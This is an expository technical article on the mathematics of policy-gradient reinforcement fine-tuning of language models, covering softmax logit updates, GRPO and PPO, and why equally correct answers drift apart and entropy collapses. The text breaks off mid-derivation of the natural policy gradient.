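# Probability-dependent policy-gradient updates and entropy collapse in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

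## Reinforcement fine-tuning on checkable answers

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to continue text fluently. Developers give the model problems, score its answers, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of training on checkable answers as the leading approach to improving reasoning, especially in mathematics.

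Most of the algorithms in use are policy gradient methods, in which the change in a rewarded answer's probability depends on how probable the answer already was. The probabilities of two equally correct answers can therefore diverge during training. The model's output can also become nearly deterministic, which researchers call entropy collapse.

### From logits to a scored response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, an unnormalised score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

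$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

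To produce a response, software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again until it draws an end marker. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model, seen as a probability distribution over next tokens, is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the weights. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a whole response, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Appending a token is deterministic and does not depend on $\theta$, so the general theory of policy gradients applies exactly to text generation, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out.

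This training differs from earlier work on human preferences in how it scores answers. The earlier work used a second neural network, trained on people's comparisons of answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a family of open language models, replaced that network with a verification function and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark, a program extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the known answer. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, used +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. It also used a language model to rewrite competition problems so that every answer was an integer, which is easy to parse.

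The gain from this training depends a good deal on the starting point. In *Tulu 3*, the 8-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned in other ways, improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. *DAPO* started from a raw base model and used a harder test, the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, on which accuracy rose from near zero to 50%.

In both systems, the correctness check depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it or how likely the model was to produce the response. A textbook solution and an odd one that the model would write once in a thousand tries earn the same correctness reward if both reach the correct answer.

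### The REINFORCE gradient and its baseline

The aim is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the gradient has to take a form that a handful of samples can estimate. The chain rule supplies one. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

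The method samples a response, scores it, finds the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely, and moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the score. Ronald Williams published it in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces his expansion of the acronym, which multiplies a "nonnegative factor" (the learning rate) by an "offset reinforcement" (the reward minus a baseline) and a "characteristic eligibility" (the gradient of the log-probability).

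Without the offset, updates are noisy. With rewards of 1 and 0, every correct response gets full weight, even on a problem the model solves 99 times in 100, and wrong responses contribute nothing. Subtracting a baseline $b$, usually an estimate of the average reward on that problem, gives the advantage $A = R - b$. The update then pushes up the probability of responses that score above the baseline and pushes down the probability of those that score below it.

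This might seem to change what the training is aiming at. It does not, and the proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so their gradients sum to zero. A baseline can therefore reduce the noise of the update without changing its average.

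The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the response it is compared with, and that the responses be sampled from the distribution whose log-probability appears in the formula. Real systems often meet the second condition only approximately. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on the same batch, so after the first step the samples come from a slightly older policy. Many systems also generate text on separate machines whose copy of the weights lags behind. If the samples come from another distribution $q$, the sum becomes $\sum_y q\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which may not be zero. When it isn't, the baseline changes the average update as well as reducing its variance.

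### GRPO: a baseline from the group

Older systems obtained the baseline from a second network, about as large as the policy, which had to learn to predict the reward from each partial response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the advantage of response $i$ is

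$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the response receives this same number.

In a group of eight responses, two of them correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, with division by $G$ as Shen and colleagues write it, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Rewards of +1 and −1, or of 10 and 0, would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Other mixtures of correct and wrong responses give the following advantages.

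| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The group mean breaks the first condition on baselines because it includes each response's own reward, but this has only a small effect. Comparing each response with the average of the *other* seven satisfies the condition, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the result equals the difference between the reward and the group mean, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. For the group above, 0.75 becomes 0.857 and −0.25 becomes −0.286. Before any division by the standard deviation, using the group mean therefore shortens the expected step by an eighth and leaves its direction unchanged.

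The division is more contentious. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that it weights questions unevenly by difficulty, and proposes a variant without it, Dr. GRPO. When only one response is correct, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks advantages nearly threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counters that a strong signal may be worth having precisely when a hard question yields one success among many failures. The uneven weighting amounts to a change of objective. For large groups and ignoring clipping, GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the gradient of $p$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct response. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) takes this result from earlier work and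 extends it to finite groups. With or without the division, all correct responses in a group have the same advantage.

When all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the normalised advantage is strictly undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. Programmers usually add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero, and the reward then contributes no gradient. This happens often on easy problems. A model that is right 90% of the time will produce an all-correct group of eight in 43% of cases ($0.9^8$), and one that is right 99% of the time will do so in 92%.

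*DAPO* reports that the share of all-correct groups kept rising during training. The method therefore keeps sampling until the batch holds only mixed groups, and AIME accuracy rose from 42% to 50% when this step was added. That was the largest gain from any of the paper's changes, but the step followed four others, and the gain might have been different in another order.

### The PPO objective

Generating text is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard way of doing so without letting the policy run off. GRPO uses the same rule with its own advantages. The objective, which training maximises, is

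$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_t$ is over the sampled tokens, and $A_t$ is the advantage of the token at position $t$. The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the batch and stays fixed while $\pi_\theta$ changes. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It equals 1 at the first step and 1.5 once the token has become 50% more likely. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer endpoint.

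Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the advantage is +1. At a ratio of 1.5, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which is a constant, so the token contributes no gradient. At a ratio of 0.5, the terms are 0.5 and 0.8. The minimum is the unclipped 0.5, so a rewarded token whose probability has fallen still receives a gradient that raises it. For negative advantages, the gradient vanishes once the ratio has fallen below 0.8. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first step on each batch, where the gradient of $\rho_t A_t$ equals $A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so that step is a REINFORCE step. *DeepSeekMath* took only one step per batch, so clipping had no effect there, whereas *DAPO* took sixteen.

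The customary $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who tried three values on seven simulated robotics tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy received 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3, while the unclipped objective averaged −0.39. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. These results are good evidence that some limit helps, but rather weak evidence for choosing 0.2 in a language model.

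GRPO averages the clipped terms over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group. It also subtracts a penalty when the policy diverges from a frozen reference model. *DAPO* leaves out this penalty.

### Entropy and pass@k

Two measurements show how much variety a policy has left. Token entropy is the uncertainty of the next-token distribution at one position:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

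Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose that after "2 + 2 =" the model gives "4" a probability of 0.99 and one alternative the remaining 0.01. The entropy is then $0.010 + 0.046 \approx 0.06$ nats. At the start of a solution, four possible first words might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, giving an entropy of 1.28 nats. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely options, which is about 1.06 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. Researchers usually plot an average entropy during training. Park and colleagues, for instance, average over the positions in each response and then over responses.

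The other measurement, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. The usual estimate from $n$ samples, $c$ of them correct, is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes a correct one. For two correct out of eight and $k = 4$, it is 0.79. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. At pass@8, the first is still at 50% and the second is above 99%.

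### Two right answers and a wrong one

Suppose a model gives only three answers to a prompt. X and Y are correct and have probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, while W is wrong and has probability 0.3. Each answer is a single action with its own logit, which is 1.79 for X, 0 for Y and 1.10 for W. Many implementations also treat the whole response as one action, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the theory of Park and colleagues gives every action in every state a free logit. In a real network, all logits depend on the same weights and cannot move independently, so actual training runs will be messier than this arithmetic.

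The entropy is $0.31 + 0.23 + 0.36 = 0.90$ nats, equivalent to about two and a half equally likely answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.7. Using 0.7 as the baseline, X and Y each have an advantage of +0.3, and W has −0.7. Because X and Y receive the same reward, a policy that gave X a probability of 0.7 and Y a probability of 0 would have the same expected reward, but an entropy of only 0.61 nats.

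Both answers have an advantage of +0.3, so the advantage cannot explain why training affects them differently. That leaves the other factor in the update, the gradient of the log-probability, together with how often each answer is sampled.

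## How a token's probability sets the size of its update

For a softmax policy, the gradient of the log-probability has a simple form. The log-probability of a sampled token $c$ is its own logit minus the logarithm of the normalising sum, $\log \pi(c) = z_c - \log\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Raising a logit $z_j$ slightly changes the first term only if $j$ is the sampled token. It changes the second at the rate $e^{z_j}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$, which is $\pi(j)$. If the logits were themselves the trainable parameters, one gradient step with step size $\eta$ and advantage $A$ would therefore change them by

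$$\Delta z = \eta A\,(e_c - \pi).$$

Here $e_c$ is the one-hot vector, with a 1 in the sampled token's place and 0 everywhere else, and $\pi$ is the vector of all the token probabilities. In *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Li (2025) treats this formula as the intended change at one position, whatever network produces the logits.

For the three answers X, Y and W, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, sampling X gives $e_c - \pi = (0.4, -0.1, -0.3)$, and sampling Y gives $(-0.6, 0.9, -0.3)$. The entries sum to zero, so the other logits together lose whatever the sampled answer's logit gains, each in proportion to its own probability. Sampling the wrong answer W gives $(-0.6, -0.1, 0.7)$, and multiplying by its advantage of −0.7 reverses the signs. With $\eta = 1$, W's logit falls by 0.49, while X's rises by 0.42 and Y's by 0.07.

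### Four measures of the same update

The size of a token's update depends on how it is measured, and not all papers use the same measure. If the sampled token has probability $p$, its own logit changes by $\eta A(1-p)$, so a rare token's logit moves further than a common one's.

The length of the whole logit update also includes the losses of the other tokens. By Pythagoras it is

$$\|\Delta z\| = \eta |A| \sqrt{(1-p)^2 + \sum_{j \neq c}\pi(j)^2} = \eta |A| \sqrt{1 - 2p + C}, \qquad C = \sum_j \pi(j)^2.$$

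$C$ is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws give the same token. For the three answers, $C = 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.46$. Li derives this expression for the length. The length approaches zero when the policy is nearly certain of the token it drew, and approaches its maximum, $\sqrt{2}\,\eta|A|$, when the policy is nearly certain of a different token.

Neither quantity is the change in the token's probability, which is what someone using the model would notice. For a small step, the chain rule gives

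$$\Delta \pi(c) \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial \pi(c)}{\partial z_j}\,\Delta z_j = \eta A\,p\,(1 - 2p + C).$$

This is $p$ times the squared length, so a rare token's longer update is multiplied by a smaller probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the result for two special cases, and both match the general formula. When one token has probability $1-\epsilon$ and many others share the remainder, the change is about $\eta A \epsilon^2$. When $N$ tokens are equally likely, it is $\eta A \frac{1}{N}(1 - \frac{1}{N})$. If we leave out the factor $\eta A$, a rewarded draw adds about 0.0001 to the probability of a token at 99%, 0.25 to that of one of two equally likely tokens, and 0.09 to that of one of ten.

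All three quantities describe what happens once the token has been drawn. Over many draws, a token with probability $p$ is drawn a fraction $p$ of the time, so the change in its own logit, weighted by sampling frequency, is $\eta A\,p(1-p)$. The table gives all four quantities for X and Y, without the shared factor $\eta A$.

| Quantity | Formula | X ($p = 0.6$) | Y ($p = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
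| Change in own logit, per draw | $1-p$ | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Length of the logit update, per draw | $\sqrt{1-2p+C}$ | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| Change in own probability, per draw | $p(1-2p+C)$ | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| Change in own logit, weighted by frequency | $p(1-p)$ | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Drawing Y once moves its logit more than twice as far as drawing X once moves X's, but X is drawn so much more often that, weighted by frequency, its logit moves more than twice as far as Y's. Each draw raises the drawn answer's probability by nearly the same amount, although relative to its starting probability, Y grows almost five times as much as X (1.26 against 0.26). When many tokens share the rest of the probability, the change in probability is close to $p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at $p = 1/3$, so tokens of moderate probability move most by this measure.

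### Do rare or common tokens dominate?

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that low-probability tokens have too much influence on training. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that REINFORCE favours tokens that are already likely. These claims appear to conflict.

The theoretical part of the case made by Yang and colleagues is a bound on gradients inside the network. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the gradient that one token produces with respect to the output of layer $\ell$. Their proposition places its length between two multiples of $1-p$:

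$$|w|\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N-1}}\,(1-p)\prod_{j>\ell} c_j \;\le\; \|\delta_\ell\| \;\le\; |w|\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\prod_{j>\ell} d_j.$$

$N$ is the vocabulary size, and $w$ is the token's weight in the training objective, usually close to its advantage. The constants $c_j$ and $d_j$ limit how much each later layer can shrink or stretch a vector. They bound the singular values of the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. At the logits there are no later layers, so both products equal 1 and the bound needs no assumption about the network. With a weight of 1, the bound puts X's update length between 0.49 and 0.57 (the exact value is 0.51) and Y's between 1.10 and 1.27 (the exact value is 1.12).

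Below the logits, the lower bound depends on every $c_j$ being greater than zero. The output layer of a typical language model does not satisfy this condition in the sense the proof needs, although Yang and colleagues describe it as unrestrictive. That layer maps a hidden state of perhaps a few thousand numbers to logits for a much larger vocabulary. Backpropagation maps the logit gradient back into the smaller space, so some nonzero logit gradients become zero at the hidden state. The upper bound still holds, so a token with probability near 1 produces a small gradient throughout the network, but a rare token is guaranteed to produce a large gradient only at the logits.

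The measurements are therefore more persuasive than the proof. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out which islanders always lie. They sorted sampled tokens into four bands of probability and found that the size of the gradient over all the network's weights was roughly proportional to $1-p$. They then updated the model on one band at a time. Updating only the tokens below 0.25 changed the probabilities of the tokens above 0.75 more than updating those tokens directly did. After a normal update, positive-advantage tokens with higher probabilities were less likely to have become more probable. Slightly under half of those above 0.75 had done so.

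High-probability tokens are also useful for training, even though low-probability tokens produce larger gradients. When the researchers excluded high-probability tokens from training, performance on the puzzles dropped significantly. Their remedy therefore weakens the influence of low-probability tokens on high-probability ones.

Nguyen and colleagues start from the average gradient instead, in which an action's contribution, $A(y)\,\pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$, has an explicit factor of $\pi(y)$. They also work through a softmax policy with two rewarded actions. Applying their formula to the probabilities of X and Y, with a step size of 1, raises X's logit by 0.18 and Y's by 0.03. These figures include the changes to each answer's logit when the policy samples a different answer, which the frequency-weighted quantity $p(1-p)$ leaves out. X's increase is exactly six times Y's, the same as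 the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap between these equally correct answers widens.

Maximum-likelihood training, by comparison, gives the two rewarded actions equal weight however likely the policy is to produce them. Without the factor $\pi(y)$, the same step would lower X's logit by 0.2 and raise Y's by 0.8. The common answer therefore benefits under policy gradient because the policy samples it more often, not because of the softmax alone.

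One part of their explanation counts the same effect twice. They write that unlikely correct responses receive updates that are both infrequent and small, because the policy rarely samples them and because of the factor $\pi(y)$. When a training run estimates the gradient from samples, $\pi(y)$ is how often the policy samples the response, and it does not also shrink each update. Y is rarely drawn, but each draw moves its logit by 0.9 units, compared with 0.4 for a draw of X. An exact calculation over all possible answers would instead update Y by a small amount at every step. Both procedures give the same average update, in which the common answer gains more, so the error does not affect the main conclusion.

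Nguyen and colleagues compare rival answers to one prompt, whereas Yang and colleagues compare the tokens of a batch, drawn at many different positions. Suppose a batch contains 900 tokens that each had a probability of 0.99 and 100 that each had a probability of 0.2. With equal advantages, the own-logit changes add up to 9 units for the common tokens ($900 \times 0.01$) and 80 for the rare ones ($100 \times 0.8$). The rare tokens account for nearly nine-tenths of the total, although they make up a tenth of the batch. (This adds magnitudes only, and real gradients partly cancel.) At any one of those positions, a common continuation still gains more on average than a rare one with the same advantage. In the example of X and Y, a draw of Y has the larger gradient but X has the larger average gain, so both claims can be true of the same training run.

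### Slow learning near zero and near one

The average update becomes very small as a token's probability approaches 0 or 1. A token with a probability of 0.001 would receive an almost full-sized update if the policy drew it, but this happens in less than 1% of groups of eight samples. Nguyen and colleagues note that the gradient vanishes at a probability of exactly zero, so training can never bring the token back. A softmax with finite logits never gives exactly zero, but this may make no practical difference in a training run of limited length.

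A token with probability near 1 is sampled often, but each sample produces a tiny update. If one token has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01, drawing the common token produces an update of length 0.014, while drawing the alternative produces one of length 1.40. Most updates at such a position are therefore tiny, with an occasional large one. The change to the sampled token's own logit, weighted by how often that token is drawn, is the same for both, $0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.01$.

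Li calls this pattern self-regulation. Confident choices receive small adjustments, which can promote stability and convergence. But the formula does not depend on whether the confident choice is a good one, so a policy that has become nearly certain of an inferior token also receives small updates and is slow to move away from it.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out how serious the problem can be. They gave every action in every state its own free logit and removed sampling noise by using the exact gradient. For a single decision, the logit of action $a$ then changes at each step by

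$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. They proved that such a policy does eventually converge on the best action. The time it needs depends on $c$, the lowest probability that the best action reaches along the way. After $t$ steps, their bound on the shortfall in reward scales as $1/(c^2 t)$, so halving $c$ means four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

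In one simulation, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the step size is 0.4. The worst action starts with a probability of 0.94. If the best action starts at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000 steps to get close to optimal.

The update rule explains the delay. From the bad start, the average reward is 0.149. Before multiplication by the step size, the best action's logit rises by $0.01 \times 0.851 \approx 0.009$, and the second-best action's by $0.05 \times 0.751 \approx 0.038$. The second-best action is nearly as good and five times as likely, so its logit grows about four times as fast and it comes to dominate. The average reward is then close to 0.9, and the best action's advantage is only about 0.1. If the best action's probability is 0.01 at that point, an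 update raises its logit by only 0.0004 after multiplication by the step size.

A small gradient therefore does not mean that training has finished. In another example by Mei and colleagues, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and the best action has a probability of $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the policy's expected reward is 0.998 below the best possible reward, but the gradient's length is about 0.0024.

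Later papers treat this as a known defect of the softmax. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) credits a separate 2020 paper by Mei and others with identifying both slow convergence and sensitivity to the starting point, and calls the sensitivity a "gravity well". According to *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026), the escape can take exponential time even with exact gradients. The paper explains that a policy can stay stuck because actions worse than the dominant one pull the average reward below the dominant action's reward. This gives the dominant action a positive advantage, and since its probability is close to 1, its logit grows at nearly the full rate.

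How much of this carries over to RLVR depends on what counts as an action. If the action is the whole response and rewards are 1 or 0, no second-best answer is worth 0.9. With exact gradients and sufficiently small steps, the total probability of the correct answers can only rise, though it may rise slowly at first. With sampling, a policy that puts 99% on a wrong answer and 1% on a correct one has about a 92% chance of drawing eight wrong answers in a group of eight, and it then learns nothing from that prompt. If the action is a single token, its value is the chance that a response continuing from it ends up correct, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One opening may lead to a correct answer 90% of the time and a rarer opening every time, which is the kind of choice in the simulation.

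Mei and colleagues show that in a sequence of decisions, the average update is also multiplied by how often the policy reaches the current state. The update for a rare token after a rare beginning is therefore reduced by both low probabilities. Eventual convergence is guaranteed with exact gradients, but that is not much help if the good continuation never appears in a sampled batch.

They also prove that adding an entropy bonus, weighted by a coefficient $\tau$, speeds up convergence from $1/t$ to exponential. The bonus keeps every probability away from zero, but training then converges to the softmax of the rewards divided by $\tau$ instead of to always choosing the best action. With $\tau = 0.1$ and the simulation's rewards, this softmax puts 73% of the probability on the best action and 27% on the second-best. For a single decision, the exponential rate is proportional to the smallest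 probability that any action reaches. That rate may be acceptable with three actions, but with a language model's vocabulary it could easily be too small for the guarantee to be useful.

### Shared weights

The factor $p$ survives when the logits come from shared weights instead of moving freely. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* writes the gradient of an action's probability as

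$$\nabla_\theta \pi(a) = \pi(a)\Big[\nabla_\theta z_a - \sum_b \pi(b)\,\nabla_\theta z_b\Big],$$

where the brackets now contain gradients of the network's outputs. An update can therefore change logits at positions that had nothing to do with the sampled token.

The mechanism is clearest in the last layer, which multiplies a weight matrix by the hidden state $h$ to produce the logits. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (Deng, Chen et al., 2025) uses the gradient of this matrix to measure how strongly each token drives the update. The gradient is proportional to $(e_c - \pi)h^\top$, so its size scales with the length of the logit update times the length of the hidden state. This applies Li's formula to the actual weights. At another position, with hidden state $h'$, the same weight change shifts the logits by $\eta A\,(e_c - \pi)(h^\top h')$. The more similar the two hidden states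 are, the more the update for one position changes the logits at the other.

This helps to explain why Yang and colleagues found that common tokens moved more under other tokens' updates than under their own. In the last layer, with unit-length hidden states and equal advantages, a token with a probability of 0.99 and one alternative has a gradient of length 0.014. Its own update changes its log-probability by the square of that length, $0.014^2 = 0.0002$ units. A rare token's update elsewhere has a length of about 1, so it can change the common token's log-probability by as much as $0.014 \times 1$ units if the two gradients are aligned. A cosine similarity of about 0.014 between the gradients is enough to match the effect of the common token's own update. If the similarity is negative, the rewarded token's probability can fall.

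Nguyen and colleagues give a general first-order formula. An update on one prompt and response changes the log-probability of any other response by the step size times the advantage times the dot product of the two log-probability gradients. If this dot product were zero for every pair of different examples, training on one problem would not affect the others.

The researchers drew four responses per training problem from the original model and tracked their probabilities through GRPO training. The average squared change in log-probability per update grew during training, and the log-probabilities of the correct responses fell. The run took 500 steps with batches of 64 problems, from a dataset of about 40,000. If no problem was repeated, the run covered about 32,000 problems, and much of the decline would have come from updates on other problems. This could not happen if the logits were free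 parameters, because an update on one problem would then leave the responses to other problems unchanged.

### What Adam changes

The formulas also assume plain gradient steps, but language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If all gradients became ten times smaller and stayed that way, the steps would return to nearly their former length once the averages had caught up. A confident policy, whose gradients are small, may therefore keep changing more than Li's self-regulation suggests. Adam only partly offsets the smaller gradients when their signs keep flipping between batches, because the first average shrinks and makes the step smaller.

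Adam receives the tokens' gradients already summed, so it cannot change a rare token's share of the current gradient for any one weight. It can change the balance across weights, because it enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are usually small. In the last layer, each vocabulary token has its own row of weights, and Adam would enlarge the updates to a row that usually receives little gradient, relative to the other rows.

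Yang and colleagues measured the probability changes in their band-by-band experiment using plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, but did their actual training using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.000001. The optimizer and learning rate affect the probability changes, though not the measured gradient sizes, so it is somewhat uncertain how much rare tokens dominate in ordinary training.

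## Why equally rewarded answers drift apart

Averaged over everything the policy might sample, the update is the one that Mei and colleagues used, in which an answer's logit moves by its probability times its advantage. (The $-\pi$ terms cancel, because the advantages average to zero.) With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is $Z$, the total probability of the correct answers, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_a] = \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - Z\big).$$

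Both correct answers have the same advantage, $1-Z$. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is the difference between their logits, so an average step changes it by

$$\Delta \log\frac{p_X}{p_Y} = \eta\,(p_X - p_Y)(1 - Z).$$

This is positive whenever X is the more probable answer and the policy still makes mistakes. One step of size 1 changes the example as follows.

| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Logit change | Probability after |
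|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (correct) | 0.600 | +0.3 | +0.18 | 0.675 |
| Y (correct) | 0.100 | +0.3 | +0.03 | 0.097 |
| W (wrong) | 0.300 | −0.7 | −0.21 | 0.228 |

The policy has become more accurate, with $Z$ rising from 0.70 to 0.77, and the ratio of X's probability to Y's has grown from 6 to almost 7. Y's logit rose, but its probability fell because X's logit rose six times as much and the probabilities must sum to one.

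A correct answer does not always lose in this way. For a small step, the change in an answer's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the average logit change, weighted by probability. Let $S_+$ be the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct answers, and $S_-$ the same sum for the wrong ones. A correct answer with probability $p$ then loses probability when

$$p < S_+ - \frac{Z}{1-Z}\,S_-.$$

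In the example the threshold is $0.37 - 0.21 = 0.16$, so Y loses probability and X gains it. If X had a probability of 0.06, Y 0.01 and W 0.93, the threshold would be negative and both correct answers would gain, because W would have so much probability to lose. Training can therefore raise the probability of a rare correct answer early on, while a wrong answer dominates, and lower it later.

### As accuracy approaches 100%

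The factor $1-Z$ slows the divergence as the policy improves. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same drift for GRPO but holds the advantage fixed, and concludes that the ratio diverges at an accelerating rate. In the example, the drift falls from 0.15 to 0.13 after one step because the error rate falls by more than the gap between X and Y widens.

The divergence never stops, though. For very small steps, the two logits change in the proportion $p_X : p_Y$, which is $e^{z_X} : e^{z_Y}$, so $e^{-z_Y} - e^{-z_X}$ stays constant, here at $1 - 1/6 = 5/6$. Y's logit can therefore never exceed $\log(6/5) \approx 0.18$, whereas X's has no upper limit. Because the three logit changes also sum to zero, we can calculate the ratio at any level of accuracy.

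| Total correct probability $Z$ | X | Y | Ratio of X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.823 | 0.077 | 10.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.029 | 33 |
| 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.010 | 103 |

Later in training, each tenfold cut in the error rate roughly triples the ratio and takes about ten times as long as the one before. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the speed of the updates but not their path, because it multiplies all three logit changes by the same number.

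### The update rule and the reward

This drift does not increase the reward. Lochab and colleagues prove that every policy with all its probability on correct answers earns the same maximum reward, whether it always gives X or splits its answers evenly. The training procedure determines which of these policies the model reaches, and other procedures lead to different ones.

Natural policy gradient is one of them. An ordinary gradient step takes the direction of steepest improvement per unit of change in the logits, whereas a natural gradient step takes the steepest direction per unit of change in the distribution itself. To find it, the method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for a softmax is $F = \text{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$. The expected gradient has entries $\pi(a)(r(a)-Z)$. Multiplying $F$ by the vector with entries $r(a)-Z$ gives exactly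 this gradient, because the average of $r-Z$ is zero. The natural step is therefore

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\big(r(a) - Z\big),$$

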